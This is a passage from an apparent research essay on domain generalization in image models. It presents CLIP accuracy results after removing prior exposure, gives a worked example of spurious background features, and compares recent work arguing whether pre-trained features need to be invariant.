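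| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, forgetting lowered accuracy by 14.0 points on clip art, 11.7 on sketches and 4.2 on the 33 datasets, which exclude DomainNet. These drops are only a rough measure of how much CLIP had gained from seeing similar images. The procedure also damaged general features, since accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.2 points, and a network that had never seen clip art might have learned other useful features instead. Still, existing fine-tuning methods lost a lot of accuracy when they started from the altered network, which suggests that part of their robustness depended on what CLIP had learned earlier.

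### Does varied data make invariance unnecessary?

The main argument against invariance methods, as Lopez-Paz's essay acknowledges, is that a network trained on enough varied data doesn't need them. The results on PACS fit this view, at least for familiar objects in familiar styles.

However, more data removes the reason to use a spurious feature only if the stable features settle the answer. Suppose that a blurred shape gives a 75% chance that an animal is a cow, and that grass appears behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels in the pooled data. If the two animals are equally common and the background is otherwise unrelated to the shape, the correct probability for a blurred cow-like shape on grass is

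$$\frac{0.75\times0.8}{0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2}\approx0.92 .$$

ERM would learn this value no matter how many images it trained on. In a country where grass is equally common behind both animals, the right answer would still be 75%. If the animal's shape were unmistakable, the grass would make no difference in either place. Varied data should therefore help more with clear photographs than with uncertain diagnoses.

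Researchers also disagree about whether a pre-trained network's features should be invariant. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, found that image features from CLIP and DINOv2 contain substantial information about the domain, while text features contain almost none. They conclude that invariance still requires training, and pull each image's features towards the fixed text features for its class. A network could still use grass to match the text features for "cow" if grass predicts "cow" in every training domain, so they also penalise information about the image that the label doesn't explain.

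Son and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the features. They found that making CLIP's whole image encoder invariant worked less well than standard fine-tuning. Their method instead trains the encoder to recognise many artificial styles and removes style information only from the output used for classification. It outperformed other fine-tuning methods mainly on the most unfamiliar datasets and roughly matched them on the rest. This fits Galstyan and colleagues' finding that a network can generalise well even when the hospital can be identified from its features.

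Lopez-Paz replies to the argument for more data that the world keeps producing new domains. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that an invariance penalty is the best way to prepare for them. On Terra Incognita, fine-tuning CLIP with ERM on the other camera sites added 27.5 points, while the best specialised method in Gan and Wei's comparison added only another 2.4.
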